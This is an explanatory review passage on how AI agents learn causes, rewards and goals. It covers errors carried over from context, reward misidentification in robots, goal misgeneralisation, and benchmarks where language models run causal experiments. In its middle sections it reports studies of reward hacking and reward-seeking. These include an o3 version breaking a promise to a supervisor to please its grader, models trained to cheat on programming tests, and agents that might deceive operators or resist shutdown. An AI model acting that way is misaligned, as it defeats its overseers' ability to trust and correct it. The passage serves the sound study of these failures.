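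The closest test is by Schmied and colleagues, who showed Gemma 2 models a history of choices among ten buttons in which one button was repeated regardless of its reward. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, while the 27-billion-parameter model chose it only 14% of the time. Reinforcement learning reduced how often the small model chose that button from 70% to 35% in histories with up to ten repetitions, but the rate stayed high with many repetitions. A deluded model would repeat itself like this, but so would a model that simply copies whatever is common in its context. The repeated choices also came from a random program, not from the model.

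In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over 100 turns and replaced a chosen share of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The models made more mistakes when the history contained more errors, and larger models were no less affected. One reading is that the model treats the errors as evidence that the writer is careless, much as the card-playing model assumed a careless player.

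Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But Sinha and colleagues point out that these models no longer had access to their earlier reasoning and never referred back to earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped ordinary models, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning was responsible.

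*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared how models responded to the same error in the user's message and in their own answer. The 14 models, none trained for long reasoning, were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own answer. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of users' errors would recover from only 28% of its own. If anything, models should correct their own errors more readily, because a user may know something the model does not, whereas the model's own words add no evidence. The effect was much smaller for errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. Models caught only 4% to 11% of these errors even when they were presented as the user's.

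Tsui traces the problem to training examples that almost never show a writer correcting a mistake. Supervised training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the gap by 76%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%. However, the test errors were artificial. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that supervised training on artificial errors does not teach models to correct themselves, even when those errors cover the plausible mistakes.

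Errors in the context can also mislead reasoning models. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 of these models wrong draft solutions and told them to check the drafts before answering. On 13 hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7% and that of the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9% to 18.8%. Telling models that the draft was wrong did not generally remove the effect. The best models lost little accuracy, and none on some sets of problems. The drafts came from other models, so the effect does not require a model to have written the errors itself.

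The effects of reinforcement learning seem to depend on what it rewards and what it exposes the model to. According to *Pigeonholing* (2026), standard reinforcement learning did not teach models to recover from wrong answers in their context. Training with planted errors raised accuracy by 43% over the standard method when the errors were in the model's own earlier turns, but models did not necessarily get better at correcting themselves over several turns.

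Reinforcement learning can also make an agent less responsive to evidence. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 7 billion parameters that was trained to question a simulated patient and then answer a medical question, with a reward only for the final answer. Its score rose from 41.25 to 61. When the researchers replaced everything the patient said with "Unknown", the untrained model's score fell by 10.75 points but the trained model's fell by only 5.5. A measure of how closely the model kept to its first judgement rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

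Zou and colleagues explain this by two weaknesses that reinforce each other. A good question earns a reward only if the agent uses the reply, and the agent can learn to use replies only if its questions bring useful ones. An agent that is bad at both gets little credit for improving either, so it learns to guess well from the opening description. To fix this, they keep the reward for the final answer but shift credit within each conversation towards steps that brought in new information or used it well. Across nine tasks, this improved final performance by up to 60 points.

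## Experiments with learned rewards and goals

The agent that questioned simulated patients raised its score by learning to guess, because its reward depended only on the final answer. A reward measures how well an agent did, but it does not identify what caused the result. If something else always accompanied success in training, the agent may learn to pursue that instead of the intended goal. The agent keeps its skills, and the mistake goes unnoticed until pursuing the wrong goal no longer also achieves the intended one.

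This can happen in several ways. Suppose a company trains an agent to repair web services:

- Reward misidentification: engineers compare pairs of repairs, and a reward model, a network that learns to predict people's preferences, turns their choices into scores. Careful repairs usually come with long reports, so the reward model gives high scores to long reports.
- Goal misgeneralisation: the agent earns a reward exactly when the service recovers, which is what the company wants. But in training the fault was always in the newest component. The agent learns to replace the newest component, and does so expertly when the fault is elsewhere.
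- Reward-seeking: the agent works out what the automatic check looks for and aims at that. If it came to believe that the check only reads the status page, it would edit the status page.

### Robots with a learned reward

Reward models usually assume that the chance of people preferring behaviour B to behaviour A depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

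Training adjusts r until it predicts the recorded choices, and reinforcement learning then searches for behaviour with a high r. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this procedure in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robot tasks whose true reward they knew. In the Reacher task, a jointed arm has to touch a target. In two others, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on a patient's arm. To get behaviour of varying quality, they replaced some or all of an expert's actions with random ones. They then used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of runs for each task.

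| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Reinforcement learning successfully optimized the learned reward. In the feeding task, the robot trained on the learned reward scored 277 by that reward, while the robot trained on the true reward scored 124. By the true reward, the first robot scored −27 and the second scored 129.

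In most recorded runs the spoon approached the mouth from in front, so the learned reward depended on the signed distance between them instead of the absolute distance. The signed distance is 20 when the spoon is 20 cm in front of the mouth, 0 when it is at the mouth, and −20 when it is 20 cm behind. The learned reward was higher for smaller values, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In Reacher, the arm's speed had no effect on the true reward but was slightly correlated with it in the recordings. The robot folded its arm and spun much faster than in any recorded run, so even a small mistaken weight on speed added more to the learned reward than reaching the target did.

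Only the Reacher mistake adds a false arrow to the causal graph. In the feeding task, the spoon's position does affect the true reward, but the reward model learned the wrong rule for how. This explains why removing irrelevant inputs improved results on Reacher almost in proportion to the number removed, but did not help with feeding.

Tien and colleagues also varied other parts of the set-up:

- Increasing the data from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but at itch scratching only from 0% to 1.3%.
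- Larger networks did not reliably help.
- Errors in the preference labels made the robots much worse while test accuracy stayed high. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.
- In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward gave 97.3% success, hiding the food from the reward model cut success to 4.0%. The spoon still reached the mouth, but the food fell off. A robot trained on the true reward didn't need to see the food.

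The failure doesn't occur in every task. In a running task whose true reward depends mainly on forward speed, the largest dataset was enough for the learned reward to rank the trained policies correctly.

### Length, style and agreement

Reward models used to train language models have similar faults. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tries to correct for five features of style, including length, the number of paragraphs and exclamation marks. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) considers length and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user instead of giving a reliable answer. Its method separates the causal and non-causal parts of a reward model's internal features, which made the scores much less sensitive to length and sycophancy.

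*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) defines what such corrections aim for. Let T(z) be a prompt and response as they would have been if the response had length z. A reward model r is free of length bias if

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all lengths z and z′

This is a counterfactual condition, from the third layer of Pearl's hierarchy. Preference data never include the same answer as it would have been at another length, so any correction has to assume what would have stayed the same. Some of length's influence is also legitimate, since an answer may be longer because it contains more of what people want. Removing all of this influence can then do the same kind of damage as adjusting for blood pressure in the drug example.

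Even a correction that works as designed may move the problem elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in a response. With the penalty, responses became shorter, but the model also expressed too much confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had started, so the penalty was responsible.

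Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response. As in the spoon example, training leads the model to responses that the test set doesn't cover. For example, *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that one length correction raised the correlation between length and reward from 0.37 to 0.44 for one reward model on an unfamiliar benchmark.

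Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections to learned rewards, none of which came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another problem. They recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward, then measuring the policy's correctness and several possible biases. A causal analysis of the preference data could not replace this test because it would need assumptions the data cannot support.

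### A correct reward and a wrong goal

The best-known experiment on goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and competently reached the end of the level. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained this way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, so most of these coins were probably in the agent's path.

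The reward was correct in every training level, but an agent could earn it either by aiming for the coin or by always going right. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Changing the levels worked less readily in mazes, where an agent trained to find cheese in the upper right corner kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across a fairly large region.

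*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions in training may not prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. If the coin is away from the end in one level out of a thousand, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of the possible reward, and training may never correct such a small loss. The proposed method instead minimises the agent's regret on the levels where that regret is highest. This made wrong goals less common but did not eliminate them.

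Sometimes training is consistent with two goals, and neither is clearly wrong. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although choosing by shape fit the training reward just as well as choosing by color. In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests but was rewarded only for the chests. Chests outnumbered keys in training. When there were more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. It overvalued the keys, which do help cause the reward.

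An agent that observes bad results doesn't necessarily correct its behaviour. Google DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that was supposed to visit coloured spheres in the right order but had learned to follow another agent. It followed a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, even though it could see its reward turning negative.

### Language agents and irrelevant cues

Later experiments have produced similar mistakes in language models, usually in a single decision rather than in an overall goal. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. They began every factual question with a tag that looked like a reference to a web index. Then they added the tag to school mathematics problems, where searching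 is useless. The agent searched on 40.1% of these problems with the tag and 0.9% without it.

Accuracy was almost the same either way, at 83.0% and 84.4%, so a test of final answers would not have revealed the problem. The training reward was also based on final answers, so it did not reflect the problem either. When Yang and colleagues had another language model judge each tool call and deducted half a point for unnecessary ones, useless searches fell to 0.3% or less. This method depends on the judge correctly identifying which calls are necessary.

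Tags suggesting computer code did not produce a comparable rise in unnecessary code use. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence, because the agent had improved at factual questions but hardly at mathematics. This compares only one learned task with one unlearned task, so other differences between search and code may matter too. The meaning of the cue certainly matters, because code-like tags on the factual questions raised useless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

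*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) found a similar pattern in models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions with annotations that usually pointed to the right answer. The models learned to follow the annotations even when they were misleading, but their accuracy without annotations stayed high. A model trained with the word "Reward" in the annotation followed annotations with related words most often, those with a made-up word less often, and those with "Cost" least often.

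An agent can also pick up the wrong goal after training. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that recent models mostly kept to their assigned goal in a simulated stock-trading task, even under pressure to abandon it. But they often strayed from it when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had done so.

### Pursuing the grader's approval

Correct labels also leave a more troubling ambiguity about what a system learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a system trained on them might learn to predict the correct label, or to predict the label a human engineer would give, which is something like what a reward-seeking model has learned. The two policies behave identically in training but differ when the engineer would be wrong.

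In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in its training for a random odd number. The prompt included stray metadata indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4.

Prompts like this are an unreliable measure, because a model may recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. The researchers therefore intervened on the model's beliefs, by a method that their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes in detail:

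1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as style guides and news articles. In these, for instance, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies programming tasks and compared how often each used single quotation marks.

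If the first copy used them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points. The opposing preference matters because a model that learned only what the grader wanted might assume that users wanted the same, and follow the grader's preference in order to help them.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method at four stages of a capabilities-focused o3 training run that included no safety training. They tested every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, using three choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three grew during training. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to anybody's wishes. The gap grew clearly on short Python tasks, but results were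 mixed on more realistic programming exercises.

They then taught early and late versions that the grader and the leadership disagreed about honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version | Taught that the grader rewards completion and the leadership wants honesty | Taught the reverse |
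|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it learned from the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed because it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the trained gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 for the original model, and 15 for the trained Kimi K2.5, up from 2. The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the beliefs it was meant to change.

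More varied training helped in CoinRun, but it may not prevent reward-seeking. A habit of running right fails when the coin is moved, whereas a model that correctly works out what each grader rewards earns a high reward in every environment. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that greater variety could make reward-seeking more likely.

### Misread causes and badly specified rewards

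The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misgeneralisation, where a model draws the wrong lesson from its training, from goal misspecification, where the goal people give it is an imperfect substitute for what they want. One way to tell them apart is to score the bad behaviour with the reward used in training:

| Behaviour | Score under the training reward | Where the error lies |
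|---|---|---|
| The agent runs past the coin | Low | The agent misread what earned the reward |
| The robot spins its arm | High | The reward model misread what the preferences depended on |
| The agent exploits a loophole in a hand-written reward | High | The designers wrote the wrong reward |
| The model breaks a promise to please its grader | High, if it is right about the grader | The grader rewards something the developers do not want |

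A causal account explains the coin and the origin of the spinning arm. But the spinning robot had optimised its learned reward successfully, so a better causal model of its own actions would not have helped. Nor would it help with a reward-seeker that already knows exactly what produces its reward, because a more accurate causal model would make it better at pleasing the grader. Such cases need a better reward or a different motive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both kinds of error can also occur in the same system.

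Scores alone may not show whether a system understood its reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models in small grid games that record both an observed reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. In one game, a shortcut incurs a visible penalty only if a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini's observed reward was 28.09 and its hidden score was 13.39. The models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, and their prompts described neither the objective nor the reward, so this gap may not be exploitation even though it looks like it.

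In another game, a Qwen3 model's behaviour looked safe because the model misunderstood what a tile did. It mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it, so it got almost the highest possible hidden score for not resisting interruption.

The models that Çağatan and Zhao trained directly on the observed reward give clearer evidence of misspecification. These models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Training raised their observed reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the models were competent enough at the start to settle on a locally rewarding strategy before they found the safe one.

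### Why a wrong goal is worse than a lost skill

An agent that loses its skills in a new setting may cause accidents, but it tends to fail at whatever it attempts. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal is more dangerous, because it can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. A sufficiently capable one might deceive its operators or prevent them from shutting it down. None of the game-playing agents did anything like this.

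Such an agent is also harder to detect. The reward models for the robots passed their tests, and the agent that made useless searches still got its answers right. A reward-seeker may do well on safety tests because it recognises what they reward, and further training may only teach it more about its graders.

It is much less clear how often this happens in deployed systems. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on levels where the coin was always at the end, then tested it on levels where the coin was elsewhere. Changing just 2% of the training levels greatly changed the failure rate, so the rate without such changes is a poor guide to systems whose training contains an unknown number of exceptions. Rates from audits of real models have a similar limitation. Anthropic warns that its frequency estimates come from deliberately searching for failures, often in scenarios tailored to the models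 being tested.

There is some evidence from commercial models, but only from training and testing. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. With its standard set-up for agents, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated. They also cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Awareness of a grader does not show that the model was trying to please it.

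## Laboratory tests of language-model agents as experimenters

More causal knowledge would help an agent that has the right goal but does not know what its actions will do, though it would not correct the goal of a reward-seeking agent. An agent can gain this knowledge by experimenting. In theory, a few well-chosen interventions can identify a causal graph, and the clones that Lampinen and colleagues trained learned a sound way of experimenting from recordings. Since 2025, several teams have tested how well language-model agents experiment in practice, using small artificial worlds in which the researchers know every cause and the agent has to find the causes by acting.

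### The blicket detector

The best-known of these worlds comes from child psychology. In 2000, Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Children have to find out which objects are blickets and, in later versions, which rule the machine follows. Under an OR rule, any one blicket turns the machine on, while an AND rule requires all the blickets to be on it at once. Both rules have the same causal graph, with an arrow from each blicket to the machine, so an agent could know the graph and still not know how to switch the machine on.

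When objects A and B are on the machine and it lights up, A may have caused it, B may have, either may have been enough, or the machine may need both. Removing B is an experiment that narrows these possibilities. If the light stays on, A is enough by itself. If it goes out, A is not enough, and testing B alone shows whether B is. With N objects and two possible rules, there are 2ᴺ⁺¹ combinations to consider, which is 32 for four objects and 512 for eight.

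In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave 85 children aged four and five a virtual blicket detector with three objects. On average the children lit it within 24 seconds, then went on experimenting for more than two minutes. They often repeated a combination or placed the same objects in a different order. An ideal learner who knew that only the combination mattered would do neither. The children made mistakes in identifying blickets, but they were more likely to call an object a blicket if it was one.

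In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the test into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. An agent could make up to 32 moves before answering questions about each object. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the AND rule than under the OR rule.

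The AND rule was not harder in itself. A simple program solved every game under both rules, in a similar number of moves, by always choosing the action with the highest expected information gain. If all remaining hypotheses are equally likely, the information gain from a result is

log₂(hypotheses before / hypotheses after)

so a result that cuts 32 hypotheses to 8 is worth two bits. The researchers also gave all the models the same ready-made observations. Under AND, the models did better with this program's observations than with those that GPT-4o had collected, which suggests that poor exploration was part of the problem. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score with the program's observations, although these left just one possible answer.

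GX-Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment that psychologists had run on children and adults. Participants first see evidence that a machine follows the AND rule, then ambiguous evidence about new objects on the same machine. Four-year-olds tend to apply the AND rule to the new objects. Adults tend to fall back on OR, and so did most of the models. The researchers suspect that models learn this bias from text written by adults, but they did not test this. They also had the models list many different hypotheses, weighted them equally, and told the models to choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses on the list, the models did as well under AND as under OR.

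The adults' bias may have come partly from the earlier experiments, in which people only watched. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, tested 306 adults on a machine with four objects. These are the results for the AND rule:

| Participants | Found the right objects | Found the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose tests and saw the results | 69% | 82% |
| Watched another person's tests | 45% | 69% |
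| Proposed tests but saw the results of another person's | 12% | 57% |

The second group learned less than the first group from the same evidence. The people in the last group, however, may simply have been confused because their results did not match their proposals.

When the rule was AND, 34 of the 51 adults who ran their own tests got both the objects and the rule right. GPT-5 did so in 22 of 24 games, GPT-5-mini in 15 and the four other models in 10 or fewer. All six models did better when the rule was OR. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, but Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models trail the top human explorers. They define that group as people who got everything right, so a model could at best have matched it.

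Models do not share every human bias about causes. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compares more than 20 models with people on 11 judgements about an effect with two possible causes. For example, if a service fails and the operators find a faulty update, high load becomes a less likely explanation. People typically reduce their belief in the other cause too little, but most of the models did not make this mistake. They followed the stated rules more closely than people, who seemed to allow for unmentioned causes.

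### Tests that can only agree

An agent can also learn slowly because it tests only cases that fit what it already believes. In a classic 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and they proposed other triples to find it. Somebody who suspected that each number was two more than the last might try 8, 10, 12 and be told "yes". The actual rule was "any increasing numbers", so 8, 10, 12 fitted both rules and could not expose the mistake. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed it, because that triple fitted only the actual rule. Only 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right the first time they announced one.

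In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game with 11 models. That total counts three Qwen models twice because they played both with and without reasoning first. Most of the models' tests fitted their current guess, and models that proposed more tests contradicting their guess tended to find the rule more often. The researchers then tried two prompts based on methods that help people. They told the model in one prompt to build a triple opposite to its last one in some respect, and in the other to look for two complementary rules at once.

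In the set-ups with reasoning, the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. In the five without reasoning, by the paper's figures, average success rose from 19% to 25% with the first prompt but fell to 13% with the second. Confirmation bias only partly explains failure. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41%, even though the model then proposed fewer tests that contradicted its guess.

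The "opposites" prompt also helped with blickets, raising the success rate of Qwen3-32B with reasoning from 57% to 86%. Fine-tuning Qwen models on number games played with this prompt also improved their blicket scores, but by less than using the prompt directly.

Testing a case that fits one's guess can be useful. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the truth is "increasing even numbers", then testing 3, 5, 9, which fits the guess, shows that the guess is wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this, but count such tests as confirmatory because the hidden rules in their game are mostly broad.

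### When the rule changes

By 2026 the standard blicket test was too easy for some models. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard machine when the prompt named both possible rules. They made the task harder by changing the rule without warning. The machine at first needed objects A and B together to activate, but after several activations it needed C, D and E.

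They compared the plain model with two versions that had scaffolding, meaning extra software around the model. One version had a plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses, and verify the answer. The other also had a monitor, a smaller model that looked for signs of trouble and could add a stage to the plan. Each version played 50 games:

| Agent | Correct overall | Stopped just as the rule changed | Correct after reactivating the machine |
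|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 70% | 14% | 73% |
| With plan | 68% | 28% | 94% |
| With plan and monitor | 90% | 6% | 95% |

The plan made agents much better at finding the new rule, but also led more of them to trigger the change and then submit the old rule. The monitor mostly prevented this. However, its designers had supplied the crucial hypothesis in advance, since one of the monitor's standing questions was whether a rule had worked for several trials and then stopped working. The result therefore does not show that an agent would think of that hypothesis unaided. Alderete and colleagues chose the measure in the last column after seeing early results, and it leaves out any agent that kept testing after the change but never got the machine to light up again.

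The scaffolding did not reliably help with other surprises. When the right objects activated the machine only 70% of the time, all three versions scored between 73% and 77%. The monitor often detected that the machine was unreliable, but the agent had no good method for weighing unreliable evidence. When the order of the objects mattered, the plain model succeeded in 20% of games and the version with both additions in 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

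### The causal parrot objection

A model might do well on blicket tasks because it has read about them. This is the "causal parrot" objection, named after a 2023 paper by Zečević and colleagues. As Alderete and colleagues summarise it, language models reproduce correlations among the causal facts in their training text. A model can correctly answer that smoking causes cancer because people have written so many times, but it can't rely on this when nobody has written the answer down. Alderete and colleagues support the objection with a 2024 finding that models did much worse on causal questions that postdated their training data.

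The objection is strong against tests that consist of questions about familiar causes. It is weaker against experiments in invented worlds, because no text describes their causes, so an agent that finds them has done more than recall them. These worlds also return new data whenever the agent acts, unlike the lists of correlations in Roy and Parbhoo's kernel argument. The agent may still be following a procedure it has read about, such as changing one thing at a time, but it can use that procedure to find causes it has never read about.

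The following three benchmarks use invented worlds. Each scores the agent's causal beliefs, either as the only measure or separately from other measures, so a lucky prediction or a successful repair does not count as understanding.

### Good predictions from the wrong graph

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) randomly draws a new structural causal model for each task to govern the properties of imaginary crystals, such as temperature, radiation and resonance frequency. The agent receives some records and can change one crystal's properties to see what happens. It must then predict the resonance frequency of a second crystal, whose other properties it can see. At every step, the agent writes down its current causal graph and its equation for frequency, so the researchers can score these as well as the prediction.

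In tasks with six variables, GPT-5.2-high (GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting) predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time when it had only records. Its graphs had an F1 of only 0.47, where 1 means that every arrow is right and none is missing. When it could combine records with interventions, its prediction accuracy fell to 80%, but the F1 rose to 0.80.

An agent can make good predictions here without the right causal graph because most of the equations are linear. Frequency is a fixed number plus a multiple of each of its causes. With five other properties, the equation has at most six unknown numbers, and an agent can solve for them using six sufficiently varied records. It doesn't need to know whether radiation affects temperature or the reverse. It would need to know that to predict how frequency changes when somebody turns up the radiation, because the temperature might change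 too.

Further tests with GPT-5-mini on four variables separated prediction from understanding in other ways:

- With quadratic equations in place of linear ones, correct predictions fell from 48% to 24%. The agent still found many of the right arrows, but not the right numbers.
- With a hidden disturbance that affected properties other than frequency, predictions stayed about as good, but the F1 for the graph fell from 0.79 to between 0.61 and 0.70.
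- With a well-chosen series of interventions supplied by the researchers, correct predictions rose to 90%, but the graphs got worse. The adults who watched another person's blicket tests also learned less about causes than the people who had chosen them.

Agents often stopped too early. Both successful and failed runs used only about half of the permitted interventions, and in failed runs the agent's final hypothesis tended to contradict data it had already collected. Telling GPT-5-mini to check its hypothesis against those data before answering raised correct predictions from 48% to 60%, or about six more tasks in 50.

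Yang and colleagues tested only four models, including GPT-5.2-high and two versions of Qwen3.5, one with reasoning and one without. GPT-5.2-high did best, but with seven variables it predicted only 64% of frequencies correctly and made almost five errors per graph.

Interventions in CausaLab also differ slightly from those of the do notation. Suppose temperature equals 10 plus twice the radiation, and radiation is 3, so temperature is 16. An agent that sets temperature to 20 replaces only the 10, so the temperature becomes 26. Under do(temperature = 20), it would be 20, because the intervention would cut the link to radiation.

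### A classical algorithm and random graphs

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tests agents in 48 worlds, each with four to seven variables. The agent sees 15 to 50 records, may intervene on a few variables, and submits a causal graph. Intervening on a variable cuts it off from its causes, and the benchmark also adds noise.

One baseline was PC, a standard algorithm that uses statistical tests of independence to find which variables have an arrow between them, then infers directions from v-structures where it can. A simple added rule made it intervene on the variable with the most arrows of undecided direction, then draw an arrow from that variable to each undecided neighbour whose average shifted noticeably. Another baseline generated random graphs without using data.

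| Method | Directed F1 | Precision | Recall | Errors per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with interventions | 42.7% | 66.9% | 32.8% | 4.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7% | 35.0% | 29.6% | 7.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 36.3% | 19.3% | 9.27 |
| Random graphs | 23.6% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 8.18 |

Precision is the share of submitted arrows that are right, and recall is the share of true arrows that the method found. Directed F1 combines them and gives no credit for an arrow that points the wrong way. PC left many arrows undecided but was usually right about the rest. The language models were wrong about most of the arrows they drew. The true graphs have 6.8 arrows on average, so an empty graph would have had fewer errors than either model's graphs, though its F1 would be zero.

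The random graphs score well because the true graphs are dense. At the easiest level, five of the six pairs of variables have an arrow between them, so an arrow drawn at random is right 42% of the time. When Deb and colleagues used sparser graphs, the random score fell to 16.9%. They did not rerun the language models on the sparser graphs. They describe their results as an audit of the benchmark, not as evidence that current models can solve the task. They tested two models with one prompt each and only eight worlds at each level of difficulty.

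The comparison also favours PC because the worlds satisfy its assumptions. They have no hidden confounders, and the researchers removed any world in which an effect nearly cancelled out. Sonnet 4.6 did better than PC at the two levels with only 15 records, where statistical tests are weakest.

Interventions seem to have done little to help Sonnet 4.6. It scored 31.7% with interventions and 36.1% when it could only observe, and it did better without interventions at five of the six levels. The samples are too small to show that interventions did harm, but the model clearly didn't get the benefit expected in theory. When given tools for calculating correlations and testing independence, both models ran more calculations, intervened less and scored lower.

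### Repairs without a diagnosis

In practice, an agent usually has to fix something, and it may be able to do so without finding the cause. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues studied this in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), using imaginary organisms from an environment they describe in *LUCA* (2026). Each organism has 20 genes that turn one another up or down, three external signals and three visible traits. One hidden fault, either a gene stuck high or low or a signal stuck on, makes at least one trait abnormal.

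An agent can run 31 experiments, in which it raises, lowers or blocks genes or turns on signals. It then has one attempt to name the fault and how it has gone wrong. Only after that can it try to restore the traits to their healthy range. These are the results for 20 organisms of medium difficulty:

| Agent | Repair score | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 35% |
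| Qwen 3.5 | 90% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 7.5% |
| Program that blocks each gene once | 70% | 10% |

With only 20 organisms, the scores are imprecise, and the 95% margin of error on Opus 4.6's diagnosis score is ±24 points. But every model did better at repair than at diagnosis. Changing a gene further along the chain can compensate for the fault, just as adding memory can keep a program with a memory leak running. Every organism can also be repaired with a single change, so an agent that tries every gene, as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did, may find a repair that works before it has any idea of the cause.

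A repair like this can lead an agent to keep a false belief, much as the agent that always restarted the service was satisfied with 55% recovery. The repair may also stop working when conditions change, because the fault remains.

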